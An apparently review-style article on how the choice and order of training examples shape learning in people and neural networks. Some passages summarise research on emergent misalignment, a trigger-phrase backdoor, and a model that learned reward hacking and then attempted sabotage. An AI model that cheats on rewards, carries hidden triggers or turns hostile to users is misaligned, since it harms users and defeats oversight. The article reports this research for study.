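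When the features that distinguish two categories are subtle, Hammer recommends showing objects from each that differ in only one important feature at a time. When the features are easy to see, choosing examples arbitrarily does less harm. *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*, a paper on learning faces, describes a similar pattern in earlier research. Comparing categories helped most when they were so similar that they were hard to tell apart, and may not help at all when they are dissimilar. Near misses are therefore most useful for teaching distinctions that a learner is likely to overlook.

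### What neural networks learn without contrast

A neural network faces the same problem when its examples lack contrast, although it doesn't keep a list of conditions that a teacher can inspect. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs from left to right past monsters and pits to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward.

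The team then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. When they moved the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. Each of these levels is a near miss for "run to the end" because it looks familiar, but reaching the end without the coin earns nothing.

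A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), considers what happens when such levels are too rare to have this effect. An agent can then earn nearly the best possible average reward while pursuing the wrong goal, because few levels expose the mistake. The paper proposes training instead on levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than it could have, and proves that an agent that minimizes its worst-case regret avoids the problem. In simple grid worlds, existing methods that approximate this were more robust than training on random levels, though they did not always succeed. Like ALIGN, these methods search for informative cases without a teacher supplying them.

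The agreeable chatbot, which improved only with corrections from the same area of mathematics, shows that a language model also needs its negative examples to be close. A conversation with a user who is wrong about a divisor is a near miss for one with a user who is right, and a conversation about Paris is not. (The two answers in a preference pair can form a near miss as well.)

For language models, the difference that matters most between two examples may be in the request rather than the answer. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but its behavior also changed in conversations unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned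 answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

As a matched control, the researchers then kept the assistant's insecure code but changed the users' requests so that they asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Since both datasets contained the same code, the code alone cannot explain the misalignment produced by the original set. A plausible explanation is that the original examples fit a broader concept, "act like an assistant that harms its users", which the stated reason rules out.

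Only the researchers could learn from this contrast, because each model was trained on just one of the two datasets. In another experiment, they put a contrast inside the training data. The assistant in the examples wrote insecure code when the request contained a particular trigger phrase and secure code when it did not. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and almost never otherwise. It had learned that the trigger separated the two sets of examples, but when the trigger was present it still generalized from insecure code to many other kinds of misaligned behaviour. A contrast can therefore teach a model when to behave in a certain way without limiting how broadly it generalizes that behaviour.

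The stated reason matters in reinforcement learning too. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, then cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misalignment.

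Models can also generalize from narrow examples in ways that have nothing to do with harm. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. In unrelated conversations, it then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as a person of that time would". Examples of modern answers to questions about other subjects would conflict with the second concept, but a teacher would have to think of that concept to know they were needed.

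## When do clear, typical examples teach better than borderline ones?

Near misses come from the edge of a concept. Other psychology research favours examples from well inside the boundary, with good experimental support in human learners.

### Recognising a prototype nobody has shown you

In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people categories of dot patterns in which every member was a distorted copy of a prototype. A later brain-imaging study, *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, used much the same procedure. The researchers made a prototype by placing nine dots at random in the middle of a grid. They made members by moving some of the dots, and moved them farther at higher levels of distortion. Participants learned from twelve members and twelve unrelated patterns. As in the classic design, they never saw the prototype during training.

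Posner and Keele found that people could classify the prototype more easily than other new members of the category. They concluded that people extract information about the prototype very efficiently from the cases they have stored. In a version of the task from Psychology Software Tools, a company that makes software for running experiments, people must sort three sets of patterns without error before the test begins.

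Eleanor Rosch found related effects in everyday categories. In her studies, people judged robins to be more typical birds than penguins, and they confirmed statements such as "a robin is a bird" faster for typical members of a category than for unusual ones. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis also asked participants to list the attributes of each item, and found that typical members shared more attributes with the rest of their category.

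These results don't prove that people store a prototype, because a learner who stores only individual cases would also find the prototype easy, since it resembles all of them. Suppose each distorted pattern is at distance 1 from the prototype and about 1.4 from every other distorted pattern, and similarity falls with distance d as e⁻ᵈ. After training on twelve patterns, the prototype's total similarity to the stored cases is 12 × 0.37, or about 4.4. A new distorted pattern scores about 2.9, and even a training pattern, which matches itself perfectly, scores only about 3.7. Some of the effect may not come from training. In later experiments, people rated prototypes as more likely members of a category even though they had seen no patterns beforehand.

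These experiments also provide little evidence on whether a teacher should show typical cases. Posner and Keele left the prototype out of training, so they measured how easily people recognise it, not how well they learn from it. To find out which cases teach best, researchers must vary the training set and keep the test the same.

### Why cleaned-up examples help people

In 2013, Gyslain Giguère and Bradley Love compared training on idealized and realistic sets of examples for categories in which the same evidence can go with different outcomes. Dark clouds, for example, usually but not always bring rain. In an idealized set, every case on one side of the best dividing line carries the same label, even if its actual outcome was different. Bownds (2013), in *Training our ability to make decisions on uncertain outcomes*, quotes their main result that people predicted ordinary cases better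 after training on an idealized set than after training on a realistic one.

Their explanation is that people decide by retrieving a few similar memories, and that chance affects which ones come to mind. Imagine that 70% of X-rays with a certain kind of shadow come from patients with a tumour. A radiologist who could weigh every past case would always answer "tumour" and be right 70% of the time. One who recalls a single past case at random answers "tumour" only 70% of the time, and is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Recalling three cases and following the majority raises this to about 0.61. More training of the same kind doesn't help, because three in ten of the relevant memories will still be of patients without a tumour. But if the teacher labels every training case with this shadow "tumour", a radiologist who recalls only one case will always give the best answer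 and be right 70% of the time.

A learner with perfect retrieval does not benefit from this relabelling because it already follows the majority. Giguère and Love tested this explanation by making optimal machine classifiers sample from memory as they believed people do. The modified classifiers then showed the same pattern as people.

Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, used machine teaching to work out which examples such a learner needs. Their learner is a fuller version of the Generalized Context Model, the exemplar model that compares a new case with all stored ones. It puts a case x in category A with probability

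$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{(b + S_A)^{\gamma}}{(b + S_A)^{\gamma} + (b + S_B)^{\gamma}}$$

where S_A and S_B are the total similarities of x to the stored A and B cases, b stands for irrelevant information in memory, and γ reflects how much the learner can retrieve. If b + S_A is 6 and b + S_B is 5, a learner with γ = 4.8 answers A about 71% of the time. With γ = 48 it does so more than 99.9% of the time. The team obtained the lower value by fitting the model to people's answers in one of Giguère and Love's experiments, and made the higher one ten times as large to represent a learner with almost unlimited retrieval.

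The task was to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length, with the boundary halfway along the scale. Category membership was partly random, so even a perfect classifier would be wrong 21.6% of the time. The team compared four training sets of twenty lines each. Three had clean labels: one with a tight clump of lines on each side far from the boundary, one with two clumps close to it, and one with lines spaced evenly outwards. The fourth was a random sample with realistic, noisy labels. The model's predicted error rates were:

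| Learner | Far clumps | Evenly spread | Near clumps | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited retrieval | 24.5% | 26.1% | 39.7% | 33.2% |
| Almost unlimited retrieval | 21.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 26.2% |

The learner with almost unlimited retrieval resembles the SVM on the threshold task in that only the innermost pair of examples matters. That pair can be near the boundary or far from it, as long as the two examples are equally distant from it. This learner does worse on random samples because twenty noisy cases may put the boundary in the wrong place. The limited learner also often retrieves a case from the wrong category when the examples lie near the boundary.

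Patil and colleagues then trained 600 people online, each on one of the four sets, and tested everyone on the same sixty lines. The results matched the predictions for the limited learner. People did best with the far clumps or the spread set, worse with the random sample, and worst with the near clumps. When shown two lines from the near clumps side by side, 97% of participants could pick out the longer one, so poor eyesight does not explain the low scores with that set.

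In the set with near clumps, every example of one category was a near miss for the other, because the lines differed only in length. The poor result shows that the advice to teach with near misses has limits. Near misses help a learner see *which* feature matters. These participants had only one feature to consider and needed to learn where the boundary lay along it, a task in which two nearly identical lines are easy to confuse in memory.

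The experiment is weaker evidence that far clumps are the best possible set, because people did about as well with the evenly spread lines. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that the idealized sets had beaten only one particular non-idealized set. The reviewer also pointed out that in real tasks a teacher may not know how ambiguous a case is.

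One answer to the reviewer's second point is to ask people which examples are clear. In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) had a preliminary group identify relatively unambiguous mammograms, then trained other participants only on those. This improved people's classification of mammograms as normal or tumorous. The method is more practical than Giguère and Love's because the teacher has to leave out doubtful cases but doesn't have to mislabel any.

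### What clear cases leave out

The far clumps worked because Patil and colleagues knew where the boundary was and could place the clumps symmetrically around it. In the chatbot example, replies become unacceptable at a rudeness score of 0.6. A teacher who wants clear cases might choose a very polite reply at 0.1 and an abusive one at 0.95. A learner that puts the boundary halfway between them, at 0.525, will wrongly reject every reply between 0.525 and 0.6. Adding more replies at 0.1 and 0.95 would only make the learner more confident in the wrong boundary. Clear examples are safest when the test cases are mostly clear too, or when the teacher already knows roughly where the boundary is.

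Examples that are too similar can also make a category seem narrower than it is. Hahn, Bailey and Elvin found that people who had learned a diverse category were less sensitive to how much a new item differed from the old ones than people who had learned a tightly clustered category. A learner who has seen only robins and sparrows, for example, may be unsure whether a penguin is a bird.

Posner and Keele reported that people classified highly distorted new patterns better after training on more variable ones. Psychologists long took this as evidence that varied examples teach better, but Hahn and colleagues point out that the early studies by Posner's group confounded variability with how recognizable the patterns were. *High variability orthographic training* (Pelzl, 2025) reviews more recent experiments that kept the number of training trials equal. In these, people learned to tell two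 categories apart better from less variable examples, though not from examples with no variability. In one of the studies, people who trained on examples close to the category average did better even on the test items furthest from it.

Variety has a clearer benefit when the feature that varies is irrelevant. Pelzl taught 24 Chinese characters to 190 students who had never studied Chinese. Half saw every character in one typeface and half saw each in three, with the same total number of exposures. All of them then had to recognise characters in a typeface they had trained on and in a new one:

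| Training | Correct meaning, familiar typeface | Correct meaning, new typeface | Time to pick out character, familiar | Time to pick out character, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typeface | 82.6% | 64.3% | 1.24 s | 1.81 s |
| Three typefaces | 77.4% | 69.1% | 1.37 s | 1.62 s |

Changing typeface reduced the one-typeface group's speed and accuracy more than the three-typeface group's. When the typeface was new, the three-typeface group was significantly faster, but its lead in accuracy was too small to rule out chance. But students who had trained only on one modern typeface did better than the three-typeface group on a new typeface that looked like it. *The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars* reports a comparable benefit from varied examples with pictures of everyday objects. Over several days of training, people became better at recognising new examples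 of objects they had seen in four versions than of objects they had seen in only one.

So a set of examples can be both clear and varied. Every character in Pelzl's study was an unmistakable instance of its kind, whatever the typeface. People in the line experiment did worse because the examples were close to the boundary, which is a different property from variety. For people, the evidence favours examples that are clearly on one side of the boundary and vary freely in features that don't determine the category.

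### From easy questions to hard ones

Giguère and Love's argument for idealizing training data depends on a limit of human memory, so it doesn't apply to a system without that limit. Developers also want clear cases because people label them more cheaply and accurately. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that even people who have or are studying for a PhD get up to 40% of sufficiently specialized physics problems wrong. If a model could learn from questions that people answer reliably, the developer could avoid most of those errors.

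An easy question is not quite the same as a typical example, though, because a question can be hard without involving a borderline case. A slightly rude reply is a borderline case of rudeness, and there may be no fact about whether it counts as rude. An answer to a hard physics problem is right or wrong, even if the person judging it is unsure which. Research on easy and hard questions mostly concerns cases like the physics problem.

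Hase and colleagues tested language models on hard questions after giving them easy examples, hard examples or none. They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that easy examples achieved:

$$\text{Supervision Gap Recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

If a model answers 40% of the hard questions correctly with no examples, 50% after hard examples and 48% after easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones. The questions came from four datasets, ranging from primary-school science to university-level mathematics and science. The team defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

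With Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, even when the prompt contained only about ten of them. Training the model's weights on easy examples gave similar results. Easy examples recovered less of the gap when the difference in difficulty was larger. On university science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. The team also ran a test that assumed hard questions are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the model did better on hard questions after training on easy questions than after training on hard ones.

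The team's explanation is that ten school questions cannot teach university physics, but can prompt a model to use what it learned from its original training text. If that is right, easy examples work by showing the model which of its existing abilities to apply, and would be much less useful for teaching it something new.

Later work is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by how hard they are for models instead of for people. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing, to the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. The method gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each question i a difficulty βᵢ, and sets the chance of a correct answer at σ(θⱼ − βᵢ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the question as the model's opponent.

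The team split each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of neighbouring difficulty. A model with 14 billion parameters that trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, did well on other easy questions, but its performance fell quickly on the harder half. On one benchmark, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones than they had been with no training. The patterns were broadly similar across seven models from two families.

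The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared each kind of training with none. On the school science questions, one of the benchmarks both studies used, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training at any difficulty level. If the gap between no training and hard training is small, easy examples can recover most of it and still improve performance only slightly.

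The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues trained models only to copy correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods by training models on 802 easier versions of tasks such as multi-step planning. Every method except plain copying improved performance on harder versions, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. When the harder versions changed how the task was represented, there was almost no transfer, and performance sometimes fell. Kordi and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, in which reward models trained on easy data could generalize to harder data, but language models trained to copy answers did not necessarily do so. This is promising for human feedback, where people's judgements often train a reward model first. But the evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed,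 since another study they review got its best results from training on the hardest examples.

### When people can judge only the easy cases

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a model on work that people cannot reliably check. Hase and colleagues suggest that their results make this problem look easier than people had thought. Whether they do depends partly on whether "easy" means easy for people or easy for models. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty are poor predictors of what is difficult for models. The strongest correlation with difficulty for models was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems. In the same set, the correlation for the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. Many questions that are easy for people are therefore hard for models. A training set restricted to what people can judge may cover a wider range of difficulty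 for the model than the easiest tenth in Kordi and colleagues' experiments. This could help explain why Hase and colleagues, who mostly used human measures, saw better generalization.

Easy examples have another problem, which no measure of difficulty captures. When people judge every training case correctly, "give the true answer" and "give the answer that a careful person would accept" produce the same labels. Only cases that a careful person would get wrong can distinguish the two concepts, and a set of easy cases by definition contains none. As with the agreeable chatbot, the developer is missing negative examples, but here nobody knows how to label them.

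The model may still learn the right concept because of what it learned before. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may lead models to rely on an internal representation of whether a statement is true, which should work equally well for hard questions. Their experiments cannot confirm that this would hold for questions that people cannot judge, because they needed hard questions with reliable human labels to score the models. On those questions, the true answer is also the one a careful expert would accept.

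## Does the order of examples matter?

Ordering examples involves two independent choices that are easy to confuse. One is whether to group the examples by category (blocking) or mix the categories together (interleaving). The other is whether to start with easy examples and work up to hard ones. A teacher could, for instance, mix the categories from the start while making the examples gradually harder.

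### Grouping and mixing in human learning

In Kornell and Bjork's (2008) *Learning Concepts and Categories*, students learned to recognize artists' styles better when paintings by different artists were mixed than when each artist's paintings were grouped together. The researchers had expected grouping to work better because it should make it easier to notice what an artist's paintings have in common. They showed 120 students 72 paintings, six by each of twelve little-known artists, with the artist's name under each. For half of the artists, the six paintings came in a row. For the other half, they were mixed with paintings by other artists. The students then had to name the artist of paintings they had not seen before. In the first round of the test, they were right 61% of the time for the mixed artists and 35% of the time for the grouped ones. When each student saw only one of the two arrangements,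 the scores were 59% for mixed and 36% for grouped.

Although 78% of the students did better with mixing, 78% said afterwards that grouping had been at least as good. Kornell and Bjork suggest that a run of similar paintings feels easy to take in, and that people mistake this ease for learning.

Mixing could help because it puts different painters side by side, or simply because it leaves more time between paintings by the same person. Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, a meta-analysis of 59 papers, found evidence for the first explanation. In experiments that varied the timing, mixing helped a great deal when one example followed another immediately. When there were gaps between them, the benefit was too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the benefit also depended on what people were learning:

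| Material | Benefit of mixing (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.42 |
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Photographs | 0.35 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Words | −0.39 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much scores vary from person to person. A value of 0.42 means the average learner in the mixed condition did better than about two thirds of those in the grouped condition. Correcting for unpublished studies lowers the overall value to 0.29, but Brunmair and Richter found signs of unpublished studies only for artificial pictures.

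Grouping examples by category sometimes works better than mixing them. To explain this, the psychologists Paulo Carvalho and Robert Goldstone argue that people compare each example with the one before it, so mixing draws attention to differences between categories, while grouping draws attention to what the members of one category share. In one of their experiments, students sorted blob-shaped "alien cells" into species, each defined by one piece of the outline. When all the cells looked much alike, students who had seen them mostly mixed were better at classifying new ones. When cells of the same species shared only that piece of outline, students who had seen them mostly grouped did better.

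The meta-analysis supports part of this account. Mixing helped more when the categories resembled each other, as Carvalho and Goldstone would predict. It also helped more when the members of a single category varied a lot. Brunmair and Richter count this as support for the theory too, but it fits less well, because learners should most need grouping to find what a category's members share when those members vary a lot.

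Besides similarity, it also seems to matter whether learners can put the rule into words. In *Optimal sequencing during category learning*, Noh, Yan and colleagues (2016) showed people 64 lines of different lengths and angles, which fell into four categories. In one version, people could describe each category with a rule such as "short and steep". The other version turned the category boundaries by 45 degrees, so that membership depended on length and angle together in a way that is hard to describe. Over the two experiments combined, accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher with grouping than with mixing when there was a verbal rule, and about 5 points lower when there was not. The differences within each experiment were mostly borderline, so the combined figures are better evidence.

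Turning the boundaries did not change the spread of the lines, so differences in similarity cannot easily explain the reversal. Noh and colleagues suggest that people look for a verbal rule by testing hypotheses. Grouped examples let them work on one category at a time, while mixed examples force them to keep four rules in mind at once. When no verbal rule exists, mixing may help by discouraging them from looking for one. The same idea might explain some of the studies with words, including one that taught French pronunciation rules and found that grouping worked better.

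### Why networks forget grouped examples

Grouping does much more harm to a neural network in training. When a network learns one task and then another, training on the second changes the weights it used for the first, and nothing in the new examples helps preserve what it learned before. Researchers have called this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, since 1989. Grouping by category is an extreme case, because the network can reduce its errors by answering A to everything while every example is labeled A, then switch to answering B when the B examples arrive.

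Russin and colleagues asked whether a single network could show both the grouping advantage and the mixing advantage seen in humans. They adapted Noh and colleagues' task for a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Each of the 64 items had two features, with eight possible values each, and belonged to one of two categories. In the "rule-like" version, one feature determined the category. In the "rotated" version, the category boundary was turned by 45 degrees, so both features determined the category. In each version, the network received 32 labelled items, 16 from each category, either grouped or mixed.

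The first networks started from random weights and were capable only of in-weight learning. With mixed examples, they learned almost every item. With grouped examples, they scored exactly 50% on the items they had just studied, because they retained only the second category. This happened whether or not the rule was simple.

The team then made networks capable of in-context learning by training them on 12,000 other categorization tasks, a procedure called metalearning. When these networks received the 32 labelled items as input, with their weights frozen, grouping worked better. In the last stage, the team let the weights change again, so that the network could learn in both ways:

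| How the network learned | Kind of category | Grouped | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, tested on studied items | rule-like | 50.0% | 100% |
| Weights only, tested on studied items | rotated | 50.0% | 97.9% |
| Input only, tested on new items | rule-like | 99.1% | 88.9% |
| Input only, tested on new items | rotated | 70.9% | 62.8% |
| Both, tested on studied items | rotated | 61.8% | 100% |

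The two kinds of learning interact through the network's errors. When the rule was simple and the examples were grouped, the network already got nearly everything right from its input, so training barely changed the weights and the network forgot nothing. On the rotated categories, it made many mistakes, so training changed the weights a lot and grouping caused forgetting again.

This reproduces the human pattern, but partly because of how the researchers trained the network. All 12,000 practice tasks had simple rules and grouped examples, so the network unsurprisingly did best with more of the same. On a second task, when the team used rotated problems for metalearning instead, the advantage of grouping moved to the rotated version. The experiment therefore shows that one network can have both tendencies, but not that learning from a prompt must favour grouping.

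### The test on language models

Russin and colleagues' better evidence on that point comes from two language models not trained for the purpose. They tested the models on the second task, in which one of five colours and one of five animals together determine a position on a grid. For example, the colour may determine the column and the animal the row. If a blue elephant is in column 3 and a red alligator is in row 2, then a blue alligator is in column 3, row 2. The prompt gave the positions of only 9 of the 25 colour-animal pairs, and the model had to work out the other 16.

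The nine pairs were made up of all five animals in one colour and one animal in all five colours, with one pair belonging to both sets. The grouped prompts kept pairs that shared a colour together and pairs that shared an animal together, while the mixed prompts listed the same kinds of pairs in random order.

| Model | Rule-like, grouped | Rule-like, mixed | Rotated, grouped | Rotated, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
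| Llama 2 | 93.9% | 83.0% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.3% | 78.8% | 0% | 1.3% |

Grouping helped both models when there was a simple rule to find. The difference was larger for GPT-3.5 but less certain, because it rests on only 80 answers per condition and was not statistically significant on its own. Russin and colleagues speculate that the models picked up this preference from ordinary writing, where related things tend to appear together.

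The best order for a prompt can therefore be the worst order for fine-tuning. If a developer finds that grouping examples works well in a prompt and then fine-tunes a model on them in the same order, the model may forget the first group. The language models provide evidence only about prompts, because the team never fine-tuned them. The evidence about fine-tuning comes from the small networks.

A developer may not have to choose between grouping examples and mixing them. A single training text for a language model can contain a series of examples, so a developer can order the examples within each text separately from the texts across training. The researchers tested this with the small network on the rule-like colour-animal task. When examples were grouped within each text and texts were mixed across training, the network generalized to new pairs and did not forget what it had learned. When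 examples were mixed within texts and the texts were grouped, it generalized poorly and forgot.

### What newer models add

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are now several generations old, and more recent work on prompts has mostly studied order in general, without comparing grouped and mixed examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several families of open models and GPT-5 on classification and generation tasks. Rearranging the examples in a prompt changed performance about as much as replacing them with an entirely different set. Order therefore still affects newer models, though this result doesn't establish which order works best.

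The effect of order may also largely cancel out on average. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how models use labelled examples in a prompt. Rearranging twelve examples left the average result unchanged, but for half of the prompts it changed the model's odds of choosing one label over another by a factor of more than 2.7 (one nat). Some parts of the network give extra weight to the latest examples, and others counteract them. With 24 of the counteracting parts switched off, the model favoured whichever label came last. Grouping examples by label may therefore be risky, because the prompt then ends with a run of one label.

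Early examples can have a lasting influence too. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave transformers prompts that began with points from a straight line and then switched to points from a quadratic curve. The more points the prompt included from the line, the worse the models predicted the curve. Extra points from the curve reduced the error, but each one helped less than the last.

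*The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on fine-tuning. Models were trained on pairs of mathematical skills, such as algebra and geometry, either one after the other or mixed. Mixing gave better results for all six pairs. The summed accuracy on the two skills was 4.8 percentage points higher with mixing, and about three quarters of that difference arose because the models trained on one skill at a time forgot some of the first skill. The small networks showed the same pattern, but the effect here was much milder, perhaps because the skills were related and the models already knew some mathematics.

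Which skill came first mattered less. The largest difference the team found between two orders was 6.2 points in summed accuracy. When they repeated that comparison twice, the differences were 1.0 point in the same direction and 1.5 points in the opposite direction. Someone who tries many orders and keeps the best one may therefore only have selected a lucky run.

Order mattered far more when the training examples conflicted. In one test, half of the answers used numerals and half spelled the numbers out. Grouping the examples by convention made almost no difference to how many problems the model solved, but it shifted the share of correct answers written in one convention by 27 percentage points compared with mixed training. In the team's mathematical analysis, mixed training produces a compromise between the two conventions, while grouped training leaves the model with the one it saw last.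 Human raters who disagree about the best style of answer could create a similar conflict, though the experiments used only written answers to copy, not preference pairs.

The effect vanished when the training input stated which convention to use. Separating contexts may also help explain why people can benefit from grouping examples without forgetting the first group. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) discusses an experiment in which people predicted what would happen next in short stories. The events followed one pattern in a café and another in a bar. People who saw long runs of stories from one setting did much better on the final test than people whose stories alternated, whereas a standard neural network did better when the stories alternated.

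Lu and colleagues built a network that infers which context it is in and gives each context its own internal signal. Like people, it learned the two patterns better when they came in groups. When it learned four mathematical functions one after another, it forgot little of the earlier ones, whereas a standard network forgot a lot.

### Starting with easy examples

Teaching machines from easy to hard is an old idea in cognitive science. In *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993), Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in artificial sentences, many with nested clauses. The network failed when it saw the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full range if he limited its memory at first, which led him to suggest that young children's short memories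 might help them learn language. He called both approaches "starting small".

Starting with easy examples also helped people in some experiments. Japanese speakers often find it hard to hear the difference between the English sounds "r" and "l". McCandliss, Fiez and colleagues (2002) trained Japanese adults on pairs such as "rock" and "lock". One group began with exaggerated versions of the sounds, which became more natural as the learners improved, while another heard difficult versions throughout. Only the first group improved when nobody told the learners whether they were right, but both groups improved with feedback. The easy start therefore helped most when learners had no other way to discover their mistakes.

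Easy examples can also teach something that hard ones require. In an experiment from *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), people without a programming background learned to merge two ordered lists and to sort an unordered one. Those who learned merging first understood the material better, and some rediscovered efficient sorting methods that split the problem into parts. The researchers' explanation is that people who know how to merge have fewer possible sorting methods to consider, which is similar to having a smaller version space.

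Machine-learning researchers took up the idea after *Curriculum Learning* (2009), by Bengio, Louradour and colleagues. One of their networks learned to recognise triangles, ellipses and rectangles, and did better if it first practised on the regular versions: equilateral triangles, circles and squares. Another network learned to predict words, and did better if it started with the most common ones.

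Other studies found that an easy start made no difference or did harm. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, could not reproduce the advantage Elman reported. When they made the artificial language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting with simple sentences became a disadvantage. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained image classifiers on easy images first, hard images first or images in random order. With ordinary training, none of these orders had a clear advantage, but an easy start helped when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

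These results are less contradictory than they look. Starting with easy examples seems to help when the learner would otherwise make no progress, or when the hard examples are unreliable. A network that trains for a long time on correctly labeled examples will get enough training on the hard ones in any order.

### Why medium difficulty should teach fastest

Reinforcement learning gives a different reason to care about difficulty. Suppose that a model attempts a problem and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it succeeds with probability p, its average reward is p. The average of the squared reward is also p, because squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing. The variance of the reward is therefore

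$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - (\mathbb{E}[r])^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 when the model succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and to zero when it always fails or always succeeds.

The variance matters because the model learns from differences between its own answers. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method for language models, the model writes several answers to each problem. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each answer has probability p of being right, the chance that eight answers include at least one right and one wrong is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.9 and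 8% at p = 0.99.

A toy model shows how the chance of success, p, affects the speed of learning. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and p = σ(θ). The slope of p is p(1 − p), so a training step of size η changes θ by ηp(1 − p) and raises p by roughly η[p(1 − p)]². The gain is 0.0625η at p = 0.5 and 0.0081η at p = 0.1, nearly eight times smaller.

The usual version of GRPO weakens this effect, because it divides each answer's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. The average size of the resulting signal is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.6 at p = 0.1, so medium problems have only a modest advantage over moderately hard ones. The argument also covers only how quickly the model improves on the problem it is training on, while developers usually care more about how well it handles new problems after training.

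### Moving past medium difficulty

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether medium problems also produce the best final model. They used GRPO to train a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. One version of the training used only medium problems, which the model currently solved in three to five of eight attempts. Another started with easier problems and moved through medium ones to moderately hard ones (two to four correct) and then harder ones (one to three correct). It moved on whenever progress stalled on a separate set of problems. A third version sorted the problems from easy to hard once, before training began. The averages over three runs were:

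| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All problems, no selection by difficulty | 64.44% |
| Easy to hard, in an order fixed beforehand | 65.22% |
| Medium problems throughout | 64.49% |
| Easy to moderately hard, with difficulty updated | 65.91% |
| The same, then 100 more updates on harder problems | 64.05% |

Training on medium-difficulty problems throughout was no better than ignoring difficulty. Moving on to moderately hard problems added 1.4 percentage points, with an improvement in all three runs, but moving on to even harder problems erased the gain. So the medium problems, which should teach fastest, did not produce the best model, although the model still needed to solve some of the problems it trained on.

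The differences are small. The best method beat the order fixed beforehand by 0.7 points on average, and in one run by three questions out of 1,319. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the best method, because Li and colleagues reported the highest test score at any point in training for the three alternatives, whereas they chose when to stop the best method without looking at the test. They used only one small model and one set of problems, so the best level of difficulty may well be different for other models and problems.

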